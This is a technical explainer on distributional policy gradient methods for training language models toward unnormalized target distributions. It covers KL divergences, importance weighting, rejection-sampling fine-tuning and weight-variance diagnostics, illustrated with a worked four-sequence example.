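# Distributional policy gradients: training language models toward unnormalized target distributions

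## Targets that can be scored but not sampled

Distributional policy gradient (DPG) algorithms train a language model to match a probability distribution defined by a formula. The formula gives a score for any finished piece of text but no practical way to produce text, so the model is trained to do that. Researchers have used these algorithms to keep a model on a given topic, to raise the share of women in machine-written biographies and, more recently, to train models that write computer-checkable proofs.

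A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or word fragments. It generates a sequence x one token at a time. At each step, a neural network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens. Models of this kind, called autoregressive models, are convenient because they can both generate samples and compute the exact probability of any text.

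Training starts from a pretrained language model, the base model a(x). The model being trained, with parameters θ, is called the policy, π_θ(x), a term from reinforcement learning. The unnormalized target, P(x), gives every sequence a non-negative score, and the scores need not sum to 1. Many papers call such a function an energy-based model, because physicists often write P(x) as the exponential of a negative energy. Dividing P(x) by its sum over all sequences, the partition function Z, gives the target distribution that the policy should match, p(x) = P(x)/Z.

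As a small example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every sequence is two tokens long, which gives four possible sequences. A binary filter b(x) rejects AA (b = 0) and accepts the other three (b = 1).

| Sequence | Base model a(x) | Filter b(x) | Score P(x) = a(x)b(x) | Target p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| BA | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
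| BB | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The scores sum to Z = 0.10. For a filter, Z is simply the share of the base model's output that passes.

### Three kinds of target

The filter target, a(x)b(x), removes the outputs that fail the test and keeps the proportions among the rest, so AB, BA and BB stay at 6 to 3 to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) prefers this target to the many other distributions whose outputs always pass the test because it is the closest to the base model, and so changes the model's original behaviour no more than the filter requires. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses it with Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, as b(x).

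Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, took a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that wrote biographies and found that only about 7% of them were about women. They wanted 50%. A filter on individual biographies can't express this goal because, as Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) explained in a plain-language account, the bias is a property of the collection. The 2020 paper's target is a(x)exp(λ·φ(x)), where φ(x) is a list of measured features of the text and λ is a list of weights, one per feature. Suppose the only feature equals 1 for a woman's biography and 0 otherwise. The model's starting rate was 7.4%, so multiplying the score of every woman's biography by about 12.5 (λ ≈ 2.5) balances 7.4 against 92.6. With several features, Khalifa and colleagues draw a large sample from the base model and adjust λ numerically until the reweighted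 feature averages match the desired values.

The remaining form, a(x)exp(r(x)/β), uses a reward r(x), a number that rates each sequence. The constant β sets how much the reward counts relative to the base model's probabilities. Many people who train language models use this target without writing it down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model, and *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proved that this is equivalent to approximating a(x)exp(r(x)/β).

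If the reward is the filter itself, the reward target approaches the filter target as β shrinks. In the four-sequence example, the total probability of the accepted sequences is 23% at β = 1, 94% at β = 0.2 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. Their probabilities stay in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1 throughout.

### Why a score does not give the next token

In the example, the base model picks A as the first token with probability 0.96, but under the target the probability is 0.6. The only way to compute the target probability is to add up the scores of all the possible sequences. Those that begin with A total 0 + 0.06 = 0.06, and those that begin with B total 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04, so the probability of A is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.6.

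Sampling from the base model as usual, but forbidding a second A after a first, makes every output pass the filter but does not give the target distribution. AB comes up 96% of the time, BA 3% and BB 1%, whereas their target probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. The base model favours A as a first token mostly because of AA, and the prohibition applies only after the first token has been chosen.

With two tokens and two steps, the sum over continuations is easy to compute. But *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) points out that the computation required grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of only 20 give about 10^94 sequences. The paper also shows that scores over whole sequences and next-token distributions correspond one to one, so the correct next-token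 probabilities exist but are hard to find.

A target that is easy to score may be out of reach for any policy. *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) describes binary strings that satisfy a cryptographic condition. A program can check the condition, but an autoregressive model cannot learn to produce such strings, however many examples it trains on.

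Sampling from these targets is possible but can be slow. For a filter, rejection sampling draws texts from the base model and discards the failures, and the rest are exact samples from p. Each accepted text takes 1/Z draws on average, which is ten in the example. Khalifa and colleagues found the word "amusing" in about 6 of every 100,000 GPT-2 samples, so a text containing it takes roughly 17,000 draws. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which reach the target through a long series of random modifications, are also slow, and it is hard to tell when they have run for long enough. Training a policy moves the extra computation to the training stage, after which generating a text takes no more computation than it does with the base model.

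### Why not maximize the score

Training the policy to maximize the average of P(x), as if it were a reward, does not make it match the target p. In the example, the optimal policy outputs AB every time and has an average score of 0.06, while samples from p average 0.046.

Khalifa and colleagues ran this experiment as a baseline. Their filter was a classifier for very positive text, and they trained GPT-2 to maximize P(x) with REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm. All 10,000 samples they then drew from the model were the same sentence: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The sentence is fluent and passes the filter, so it scores well under P. Many sequences pass a filter, but the product of the filter and the base model's probability usually has a single peak.

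Maximizing the filter b(x) alone does not help because, as Dymetman notes, this objective cannot distinguish between policies that stay within AB, BA and BB. All of them get a perfect score, including one that only produces BB. When Khalifa and colleagues tried this objective, the model drifted far from ordinary English and produced phrases like "high quality performance high quality performance". Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this kind of collapse is unavoidable under plain reward maximization. They add that better exploration during training would not fix it, because the collapsed policy is the correct solution to the problem as posed.

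### Two ways to measure a mismatch

If the aim is to match p, training needs a measure of how far the policy is from it. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

- Forward KL: KL(p‖π) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/π(x)), an average under the target. It is large when the policy misses something the target covers.
- Reverse KL: KL(π‖p) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/p(x)), an average under the policy. It is large when the policy produces what the target excludes.

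Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy equals the target and positive otherwise, but they can rank imperfect policies differently. A policy with probabilities (0.30, 0.42, 0.21, 0.07) for AA, AB, BA and BB fails the filter 30% of the time but keeps the accepted sequences in the target's proportions. Its forward KL is log(1/0.7), about 0.36, and its reverse KL is infinite because it produces AA, which has zero probability under the target. A policy that always outputs AB has a reverse KL of log(1/0.6), about 0.51, and an infinite forward KL because it never produces BA or BB, which have positive probability under the target.

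Forward KL is usually called mass-covering because minimizing it pushes the policy to spread over everything in the target, even though this puts some probability on bad outputs. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because minimizing it can concentrate the policy on a few likely sequences and leave out the others.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the contrast between these labels holds when the policy is too limited to match the target. A sufficiently flexible policy can match it by minimizing either divergence, and they consider large pretrained models flexible enough. Dymetman instead treats a policy that cannot quite represent the target as the typical case in practice. This disagreement matters a good deal for reward targets.

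For filter targets it matters less, because reverse KL fails for a more basic reason. An ordinary language model gives every token nonzero probability, so it gives some to rejected sequences, which makes its reverse KL to the filter target infinite however well it has trained. Reverse KL therefore cannot rank such policies, but forward KL can. In the example, the base model puts 0.90 on a sequence that the target excludes, yet its forward KL is only log 10, or about 2.3. The original form of DPG minimizes forward KL.

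### Weighted samples and what they are worth

Forward KL is an average under p, which is computationally hard to sample from. Importance sampling instead draws sequences from another distribution, the proposal q(x), and multiplies each sequence's contribution by the importance weight p(x)/q(x). The weights correct for q producing some sequences more or less often than p would. The weighted average under q then equals the plain average under p, provided that q gives some probability to every sequence that p does.

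Z is usually unknown, and so is p(x), but the weight P(x)/q(x) is still computable. The average weight over samples from q estimates Z, and dividing each weight by that estimate gives an approximately normalized weight. Averages that use these normalized weights are slightly biased in any finite sample, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

Let the proposal in the example be the base model, q = a. The normalized weight of AA is 0. The weight of AB is 0.6/0.06 = 10, and BA and BB also come to 10. Normalized weights always average 1 under the proposal, so their variance is

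0.90 × (0 − 1)² + 0.10 × (10 − 1)² = 0.9 + 8.1 = 9.

The variance indicates how much information is lost by weighting. The effective sample size is the number of direct samples from p that would be as informative as the weighted samples. A standard approximation for N samples is N divided by (1 + variance). Here, 100 weighted samples are as informative as about 100/10 = 10 direct samples, because only about ten of 100 draws from the base model pass the filter and the other ninety have weight zero.

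A different proposal can do much better. If q gives each of the four sequences probability 0.25, the weights are 0, 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4, the variance drops to 0.84, and 100 samples have an effective sample size of about 54. This q models the original text poorly, but it wastes only a quarter of its draws on AA. Real filters often accept far less than 10% of the base model's output, which makes the variance correspondingly larger when the base model is the proposal.

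### Where the problem came from

Parshakova and colleagues at Naver Labs Europe, a French laboratory of the South Korean internet company Naver, arrived at this form of the problem in 2019 while trying to build a sequence model that could learn from a few thousand examples. Their Global Autoregressive Model multiplies an ordinary autoregressive model, trained on the small dataset, by a factor exp(λ·φ(x)) built from features chosen in advance. They tested it on random binary strings of length 30. In some datasets every string contained a fixed substring, or motif, and in others about 90% did.

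Training has two stages. Training-1 fits λ to the data, which yields a good unnormalized P(x) that can't generate text quickly. Training-2 turns P(x) into a sampler by drawing 20,000 strings with rejection sampling and training a new autoregressive model on them with ordinary supervised learning. In one run with 5,000 training strings, the motif appeared in 4.5% of the initial model's output and 95.9% of the final model's. One of the features was a detector for that motif, which the paper describes as an extreme form of prior knowledge. The run is therefore better evidence that the two-stage procedure works than that useful features are easy to find.

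Parshakova and colleagues noticed that learning P(x) was easier than extracting a sampler from it. They used rejection sampling, which needs a known upper bound on P(x)/q(x) unless the target only filters the proposal's output. Their simple features provided such a bound, but most targets do not. Later that year, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) treated Training-2 as a separate problem, for any P(x) regardless of its source. It proposed the first distributional policy gradient, which trains the policy without sampling from p.

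## The gradient as weighted imitation

If samples from the target p were available, training a policy to match it would be ordinary supervised learning, which adjusts the parameters to make each sample more probable. Distributional policy gradient makes the same kind of adjustment using samples from a different distribution, and corrects for the difference by making some adjustments larger than others.

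### From the divergence to an update

Forward KL splits into two sums:

KL(p‖π_θ) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log π_θ(x)

The first sum doesn't involve θ, so training can't change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models. Minimizing forward KL and minimizing cross-entropy are therefore the same task, as Khalifa and colleagues note. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. Then

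∇KL(p‖π_θ) = −Σ p(x) ∇log π_θ(x)

This is minus an average under p, which is still the distribution that nobody can easily sample from. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) turns it into an average under the proposal:

∇KL(p‖π_θ) = −Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · ∇log π_θ(x)

Finally, p(x) = P(x)/Z, and Z is the same for every x, so it moves to the front:

∇KL(p‖π_θ) = −(1/Z) · Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · ∇log π_θ(x)

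A computer can estimate the last sum by drawing sequences from q and averaging. Training steps go against the gradient, which removes the minus sign. For a sequence x drawn from q, the update is

θ ← θ + α · [P(x)/q(x)] · ∇log π_θ(x)

where α is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size.

The update omits the factor 1/Z because it is a positive constant, which scales every step equally without changing its direction. Using the update at learning rate α is therefore identical to using normalized weights p(x)/q(x) at rate αZ. This works only for a single target. When the target depends on a prompt, each prompt has its own constant Z_c, and no single learning rate can absorb them all.

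The log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the weight P(x)/q(x) multiplies the usual next-token gradient at every position. A programmer can therefore turn supervised fine-tuning code into DPG by multiplying each sequence's loss by this weight. All the tokens in a sequence get the same weight, including those that did not affect whether the sequence passed the filter.

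As in importance sampling, q must give positive probability to every sequence that p does. Suppose that in the four-sequence example q produced only AB and BA. The updates would train the policy toward a 2-to-1 mixture of AB and BA, and BB, which should make up 10% of the output, would never contribute. Nothing would look wrong during training, because the weights for AB and BA would be ordinary. An ordinary language model meets the condition if samples come from its full distribution, but it may not meet it if sampling is limited to the most likely tokens, as is common.

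### One update on four sequences

A policy for the two-token language needs three numbers: the probability that the first token is A, the probability of A after a first A, and the probability of A after a first B. In the base model these are 0.96, 0.9375 and 0.75. In the target they are 0.6, 0 and 0.75, so the first two need to fall and the third is already correct.

Let the proposal q be the base model a, and suppose that 100 draws match its probabilities exactly, giving 90 AA, 6 AB, 3 BA and 1 BB. The weight P(x)/q(x) is then b(x), so the 90 copies of AA have weight 0 and the other 10 draws have weight 1.

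Neural networks store such probabilities as logits, and here the logit of A is log(π(A)/(1 − π(A))). The gradient of log π_θ(x) with respect to the first-token logit is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 when the sequence begins with A, and 0 − 0.96 = −0.96 when it begins with B. Averaged over the 100 draws, the weighted gradient is

(6 × 0.04 − 4 × 0.96) / 100 = −0.036

This is Z times −0.36, which is the target probability 0.6 minus the current probability 0.96. For the logit of A after A, only the six copies of AB contribute, and the average is 6 × (−0.9375) / 100, or about −0.056. For the logit of A after B, the three copies of BA contribute +0.25 each and the single BB contributes −0.75, so they cancel.

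A learning rate of 10 makes the effect visible in a single step:

| Sequence | Before | After one update | Target p(x) | New weight P(x)/π_θ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.900 | 0.845 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| BA | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| BB | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.1 | 0.71 |

The pass rate rises from 10% to 15.5%, and the forward KL falls from 2.30 to 1.87. AA has zero weight, so no term in the update pushes it down directly. It loses probability only because the others gain probability and the total must stay at 1.

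The last column gives the weights for the next step if the new policy also becomes the proposal. AB gained proportionally more than BA and BB in the first step, and its weight is now lower than theirs.

### The resemblance to reward maximization

REINFORCE draws a sequence from the policy and updates

θ ← θ + α · R(x) · ∇log π_θ(x)

where R(x) is the reward. Setting q = π_θ in the DPG update gives exactly this form, with P(x)/π_θ(x) in place of R(x). It is tempting to conclude that DPG is reinforcement learning with an unusual reward, and that it trains the policy to make P(x)/π_θ(x) as large as possible on average.

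It can't be doing that, because the average never changes:

Σ π_θ(x) · P(x)/π_θ(x) = Σ P(x) = Z

A plot of the average pseudo-reward over a training run is useless as a measure of progress. It would be flat apart from sampling noise, because the average is 0.10 for every policy that gives some probability to everything in the target. The base model passes the filter 10% of the time, with weight 1, so its average is 0.10. A nearly collapsed policy that outputs AB 98% of the time and BA and BB 1% each has weights of about 0.06, 3 and 1, and its average is also 0.10. For a policy that matches the target perfectly, every accepted sequence has weight 0.10. By contrast, a policy that always outputs AB has an average of 0.06, because it gives zero probability to BA and BB.

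Korbak and colleagues explain where the analogy goes wrong. An ordinary reward depends only on the text, but P(x)/π_θ(x) also depends on the parameters. By the product rule, the gradient of an average reward R_θ that depends on θ has two terms:

∇ Σ π_θ(x) R_θ(x) = Σ π_θ(x) ∇R_θ(x) + Σ π_θ(x) R_θ(x) ∇log π_θ(x)

The second is the REINFORCE term. The first comes from the change in the reward itself, and for an ordinary reward it is zero. For R_θ(x) = P(x)/π_θ(x), the chain rule gives

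∇R_θ(x) = −[P(x)/π_θ(x)] · ∇log π_θ(x)

so the first term equals the second with the opposite sign, and the two cancel exactly, as they must for an average that is constant. DPG follows the second term alone, which is a positive multiple of the downhill direction of forward KL. One practical consequence is that the code has to treat the weight as a fixed number. Software that computes gradients automatically will otherwise differentiate through π_θ(x) in the denominator and produce a different update.

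A reward that depends on θ doesn't always cause this problem. The usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, r(x) − β log(π_θ(x)/a(x)), also contains the policy. Korbak and colleagues show that the first term of its gradient is −β times the average of ∇log π_θ(x) under the policy. That average is zero because the probabilities sum to 1 for every θ. The REINFORCE term is therefore the whole gradient, and training does maximize the penalized reward.

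The difference matters most for a policy that has begun to collapse. Under REINFORCE, the average pull toward a sequence is π_θ(x)R(x), so sequences the policy already favours get the most reinforcement. Under DPG with q = π_θ, it is π_θ(x) · P(x)/π_θ(x) = P(x), however rarely the policy produces the sequence. The policy that outputs AB 98% of the time produces only sequences that pass the filter, so REINFORCE with the filter as reward has an average update of zero and leaves the policy unchanged. DPG weights each BA sample by 3 and each AB sample by 0.06, which moves the policy back toward the 6 to 3 to 1 mixture.

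*$D^2$-OPD* (2026) trains a student model to match a target built from a teacher's next-token probabilities, and it uses forward KL for a similar reason. As the student's probability for a token approaches zero, the forward-KL gradient on that token's logit approaches minus the target probability, while the reverse-KL gradient vanishes. Training with forward KL can therefore still raise the probability of a token that the student almost never produces.

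Although the two algorithms have different objectives, they face the same estimation problem at each step. While θ is fixed, P(x)/π_θ(x) is a constant for each sample, so Korbak and colleagues can borrow noise-reduction techniques from reinforcement learning, such as subtracting Z from the weight. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, adds that techniques that combine information from several values of θ are harder to transfer, because this ratio, the pseudo-reward, changes with θ.

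### Supervised learning and filtered fine-tuning

Two choices of proposal reduce DPG to familiar methods. With q = p, every normalized weight is 1 and the update is plain supervised learning. Khalifa and colleagues point out that the samples come fresh from p instead of the usual fixed dataset.

The other choice is to keep q = a throughout and use a binary filter. The weight is then b(x), as in the worked example, and training consists of generating text with the base model, discarding whatever fails the filter and imitating the rest. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as very widely used but poorly documented, and lists OpenAI's WebGPT, an early Anthropic assistant and Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the systems whose developers used it.

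Kruszewski and colleagues prove the equivalence in an appendix. They start from the DPG gradient with the policy as proposal, multiply and divide by the base model's probability, and obtain an average over base-model samples weighted by b(x)/Z. Up to the constant, this is the gradient of the cross-entropy on the filtered samples. The proof assumes a pass-or-fail test applied to samples from the base model, so it doesn't cover a common variant in which developers score several answers to each prompt with a reward model and keep the best. In that variant, whether an answer is kept depends on the other answers in the batch.

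Kruszewski and colleagues identify two practical differences between rejection-sampling fine-tuning and DPG with an updated proposal. The first is efficiency. The base model's pass rate never improves, so in the four-sequence example nine draws in ten are wasted throughout, whereas a policy used as its own proposal wastes fewer as it learns. The second is overfitting. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains on a finite pool of accepted texts, which the model can memorize, while DPG keeps drawing new ones. This difference is partly a matter of habit, since a developer could also keep drawing new texts from the base model, using 1/Z draws for each accepted one.

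Developers often get around the low pass rate by sampling from a partly trained model, filtering again, and training on the samples that pass. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as following this pattern. In that paper's analysis, each round minimizes the cross-entropy to a distribution proportional to μ(x)R(x), where μ is the distribution that generated the data. Unlike the DPG target, this target changes when μ changes.

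After one update, the accepted outputs of the policy in the table are 64% AB, 27% BA and 9% BB. Imitating them without weights would train the next model toward those proportions, although the target is 60%, 30% and 10%. The DPG weights of 0.61, 0.71 and 0.71 restore the correct proportions, because dividing by q(x) cancels any skew in the current proposal. With a pass-or-fail filter, the drift comes only from imperfect training, because a policy that fitted each round exactly would stay at p. With a graded reward, the policy drifts even if it fits every round exactly, because the successive training targets are a(x)R(x), a(x)R(x)² and so on. This eventually concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring texts.

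*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* reports that negative examples can make training fail catastrophically, and that imitating only successes makes it stable. But hard problems may yield few successes, so much of the computation used to generate text is wasted. The basic DPG update has the same drawback when the target is a filter, because a failed sample has weight zero and contributes nothing to the gradient.

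### The first experiments

Parshakova and colleagues introduced DPG in December 2019 in two versions. The on-policy version draws its samples from the current policy, with weight P(x)/π_θ(x). The off-policy version draws them from a separate proposal q, with weight P(x)/q(x). Policy and proposal begin as copies of the same initial model. The algorithm then alternates between updating the policy on samples from q and checking whether the policy has become better than q, in which case a copy of the policy becomes the new proposal. (Khalifa and colleagues later based this check on an estimate of the KL divergence.)

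They tested it on the 30-bit strings from their work on Global Autoregressive Models. The fixed motif in the data appears in roughly one random string in 100 for the shorter motifs and one in 1,000 for the longer ones. The training sets ranged from 500 to 20,000 strings. The policies were LSTMs, recurrent neural networks that were standard for text before transformers. The initial model, an LSTM trained on the same strings, was the autoregressive part of P(x).

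The natural benchmark is distillation, their earlier method, which trains a new LSTM on exact samples from p, which DPG doesn't need. The distillation experiments show how much a policy can gain from P(x) when data are scarce. With 500 training strings, the initial model's cross-entropy on held-out strings was 24% higher than the distilled model's, averaged over several motifs and feature sets. With 20,000 strings it was 1% lower, by which point the initial model had learned the motif on its own.

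The gap at 500 strings is larger than it may seem, because most bits in these strings are random and no model can predict them. In one example from Parshakova and colleagues' earlier paper, with a 14-bit motif, even a perfect model would have a cross-entropy of 0.45 nats per character (a nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm). That is about two-thirds of the cross-entropy from guessing every bit by coin flip, which is about 0.69.

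Most of this gain comes from P(x), which includes features that the initial model had too little data to discover. A fair test of DPG as a training method is therefore how closely its policy matches one distilled from the same P(x). This test requires a setting where rejection sampling is feasible, such as short strings over a two-symbol alphabet.

Parshakova and colleagues found on-policy DPG unstable and off-policy DPG more stable. A likely reason is that only the off-policy weights have an upper bound, even though the policy should become a better proposal than the initial model as it approaches the target. With the initial model as proposal, the weight reduces to exp(λ·φ(x)), the part of P(x) that comes from the features. In the 14-bit example, the fitted λ makes this at most 1 for strings with the motif and about 0.00004 for those without.

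The on-policy weight P(x)/π_θ(x) has no upper bound, because its denominator changes during training. If updates happen to lower the probability of BA in the four-sequence example from 0.01 to 0.001, its weight rises from 3 to 30. The average pull toward BA is unchanged, but the steps that produce it are ten times rarer and ten times larger, and each one can disturb the rest of the policy. Kruszewski and colleagues, who also sample from the current policy, found their method unstable near the forward-KL end of its range unless they capped the pseudo-reward.

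Methods that match next-token distributions can avoid the problem. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same identity for a single token: the forward-KL gradient is minus the average, under the policy, of the weight times ∇log π_θ. *D²-OPD* notes that estimates based on tokens sampled from the student can have high variance, because the weight becomes large wherever the target favours a token that the student rarely produces. It therefore sums the gradient exactly over the teacher's most likely tokens instead of sampling. DPG has to rely on weighted samples because its sum runs over whole sequences, and there are far too many of them to add up.

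## When the variance of the weights makes training fail

Weighted samples give the correct gradient on average, but each update uses only a few hundred or a few thousand of them. If the weights vary widely, a handful of samples determine almost all of the update. How bad this gets depends on the target, the proposal and the length of the text.

### How fast the variance grows

With a filter target and the base model as proposal, the normalized weight p(x)/a(x) is 1/Z for accepted text and 0 for rejected text. Accepted text comes up with probability Z, so the average squared weight, or second moment, is Z × (1/Z)² = 1/Z. Normalized weights average 1, so their variance is 1/Z − 1. That is 9 in the four-sequence example and about 17,000 for the word "amusing" in GPT-2's output (Z ≈ 0.00006). Every accepted text has log(p(x)/a(x)) = −log Z, so the forward KL, KL(p‖a), is also −log Z, which is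 2.3 in the example and 9.7 for "amusing".

The gradient is equally noisy. The average squared size of a weighted gradient is 1/Z times what it would be if the sample came directly from p.

For a reward target a(x)exp(r(x)/β), suppose that the rewards of the base model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. (The mean cancels anyway.) The average of exp(r/β) is then exp(σ²/2β²), and the average of its square is exp(2σ²/β²). The second moment of the normalized weight is therefore

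exp(2σ²/β²) / [exp(σ²/2β²)]² = exp(σ²/β²)

The square of β sits inside an exponential, so modest changes in β have enormous effects. The target's rewards are also normally distributed, with the same spread but an average σ/β standard deviations higher. For σ = 1:

| β | Target's average reward, in standard deviations above the base model's | Base-model samples that reach it | Second moment of the weight |
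|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

At β = 0.2, the base model almost never writes the target's typical outputs. Real rewards are often bounded above, which makes the problem milder. If the reward is a pass-or-fail test, for instance, the second moment never exceeds 1/Z, however small β is.

The variance of the weights can grow rapidly with text length when the proposal differs slightly from the target at every token. Suppose, for simplicity, that the weight of a text is a product of independent ratios, one per token, each with an average of 1 and a second moment of 1.01, so that each ratio typically differs from 1 by about 10%. Second moments of independent factors multiply, so the second moment of the weight is 1.01⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5 for a 40-token text and 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000 for a 1,000-token text. Real tokens aren't independent,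 so these figures illustrate the kind of growth to expect, not its exact rate.

The variance does not grow this way when the target is a filter and the proposal is the base model. The weight is then b(x)/Z, because the base model's probability a(x) cancels, and its variance depends only on the pass rate. When the proposal is the policy, the weight contains the ratio a(x)/π_θ(x), which is a product over all the tokens, so on-policy DPG can fail on long texts even when the pass rate is high.

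### How many samples are enough

The variance can overstate how many samples are needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that an accurate estimate requires roughly exp(KL(p‖q)) samples when the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average for texts drawn from p. If the log weight has a typical spread of s, a sample size is large enough when its logarithm exceeds the KL by a few multiples of s, and too small when its logarithm falls short by a few multiples.

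For a filter with the base model as proposal, exp(−log Z) = 1/Z, so the variance and the KL agree. In other cases they can differ greatly. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples uses 100 flips of a fair coin to estimate averages for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give about 3,700 samples from the KL and 2.8 million from the variance. Extremely rare outcomes with enormous weights inflate the variance but matter little for most averages. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) adds that about exp(KL) samples are still required when the second moment is infinite, if the KL is finite.

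For the reward target at β = 0.2, the KL is σ²/2β² = 12.5, and exp(12.5) is about 270,000, far below 7 × 10¹⁰. The log weight has a spread of s = σ/β = 5, so adding one s to the log of the sample size multiplies the sample size by about 150. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error vanishes exactly when the sample size becomes much larger than the weight of a typical draw from the target. At 270,000 samples, half of the target's draws have normalized weights above the sample size, so 270,000 is in the middle of the transition and is not a safe sample size. A batch of 2,048 is far too small by either measure.

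When DPG uses the policy as its own proposal, training minimizes KL(p‖q), so progress in training reduces the number of samples the next step requires. In the four-sequence example, one update lowered the forward KL from 2.30 to 1.87 and the required sample size from 10 to about 6.5. Beh and colleagues also prove that the proposal's pass rate is at least exp(−KL(p‖q)). After that update, the bound was 15.4% and the actual pass rate was 15.5%.

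These sample sizes are for a single accurate estimate, but training doesn't need an accurate estimate at every step. With a small learning rate, the errors of successive updates partly cancel, so training can still progress with batches much smaller than exp(KL), though more slowly. The cancellation fails when a rare, large update changes the policy substantially before other updates can offset it.

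### How individual updates go wrong

The simplest failure is a batch with no accepted text. If the filter accepts a fraction Z of samples, the probability that it rejects all N samples in a batch is (1 − Z)^N. With Z = 1 in 10,000 and a batch of 2,048, this probability is 81%. The gradient in those batches is exactly zero, so they waste computation but don't harm the model. About nine in ten of the other batches contain exactly one accepted text, and the update trains the model to imitate that text.

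Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, had this problem with a small model that writes children's stories. Their filter accepted only stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Samples from the base model generally included none that passed, and finding one could take hundreds of thousands of draws. When they compared training methods, they replaced the filter with the classifier's probability, so that every story had some weight, and stories rated more likely to be toxic had more. This lets the policy learn from near misses, but it changes the target, which then also includes some harmless stories.

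A batch can also contain many accepted texts and still depend on one of them. Suppose that in the four-sequence example the policy is its own proposal and now produces BB only once in 10,000 draws. The weight P(x)/π_θ(x) of BB is then 0.01/0.0001 = 100. About 90% of batches of 1,000 contain no BB. When one does appear, all the AB and BA samples together have a weight of about 90, so the single BB supplies more than half of the total weight, although BB should make up only 10% of the output.

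Parshakova and colleagues attributed their trouble with on-policy DPG partly to the constantly changing sampling distribution. This change can create a feedback loop even when no weight is large. For example, suppose a policy is close to the target, except that it produces BB 1% of the time instead of 10%, and is trained on batches of 50. About 61% of the batches contain no BB, and these train the policy only on AB and BA, which lowers the probability of BB further. If it falls to 0.5%, BB is missing from 78% of batches, so even more of the updates lower it. A fixed proposal would keep producing BB at the same rate.

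Missing support is different because drawing more samples cannot fix it. A common cause is top-p sampling, which at each step keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a total probability such as 0.95. The base model in the example picks A first with probability 0.96, so top-p sampling at 0.95 always starts with A. After an A, the probability of another A is 0.9375, which is below 0.95, so both tokens remain available. The proposal therefore produces AA 93.75% of the time and AB 6.25%. BA and BB, which make up 40% of the target, never appear, and training leads to a policy that always outputs AB. The weights must also be computed with the probabilities under top-p sampling, because the model's ordinary probabilities describe a different distribution from the one that produced the samples.

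### Diagnostics that look healthy

The effective sample size is usually estimated from the weights in the batch as (Σw)²/Σw². If one sample's weight dominates, the estimate is close to 1, so the problem is easy to detect. But the estimate doesn't account for texts that the proposal never produced.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example that can be adapted to text. A proposal chooses uniformly among a million texts, while the target puts just over half of its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. In 99% of batches of 10,000 samples, that one text doesn't appear. All the weights in such a batch are equal, so the estimated effective sample size is 10,000, the maximum possible. But the true second moment of the weights is about 250,000, so 10,000 weighted samples are worth less than one sample drawn directly from the target.

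They also proved that a standard test, which stops when the estimated variance falls below a threshold, is unsound. With high probability, the test stops by a sample size that depends only on the threshold, however hard the problem is. The bound on that sample size is far too large to matter in practice (about 10³⁰³ for a threshold of 0.1), but the fault also appears in ordinary cases. In the coin example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a run of up to a million samples, even where the actual error was not small.

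Chatterjee and Diaconis propose instead dividing the largest weight in the batch by the sum of all the weights, and averaging this share over repeated batches. An average below about 0.01 suggests that the sample is large enough. The test does not require knowing Z, and in the coin example it correctly showed that the small samples were inadequate. It still fails in the example with a million texts, as Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge, because equal weights give a share of 1 in 10,000. A large share is therefore good evidence that the sample is too small, but a small share is weaker evidence that it is large enough.

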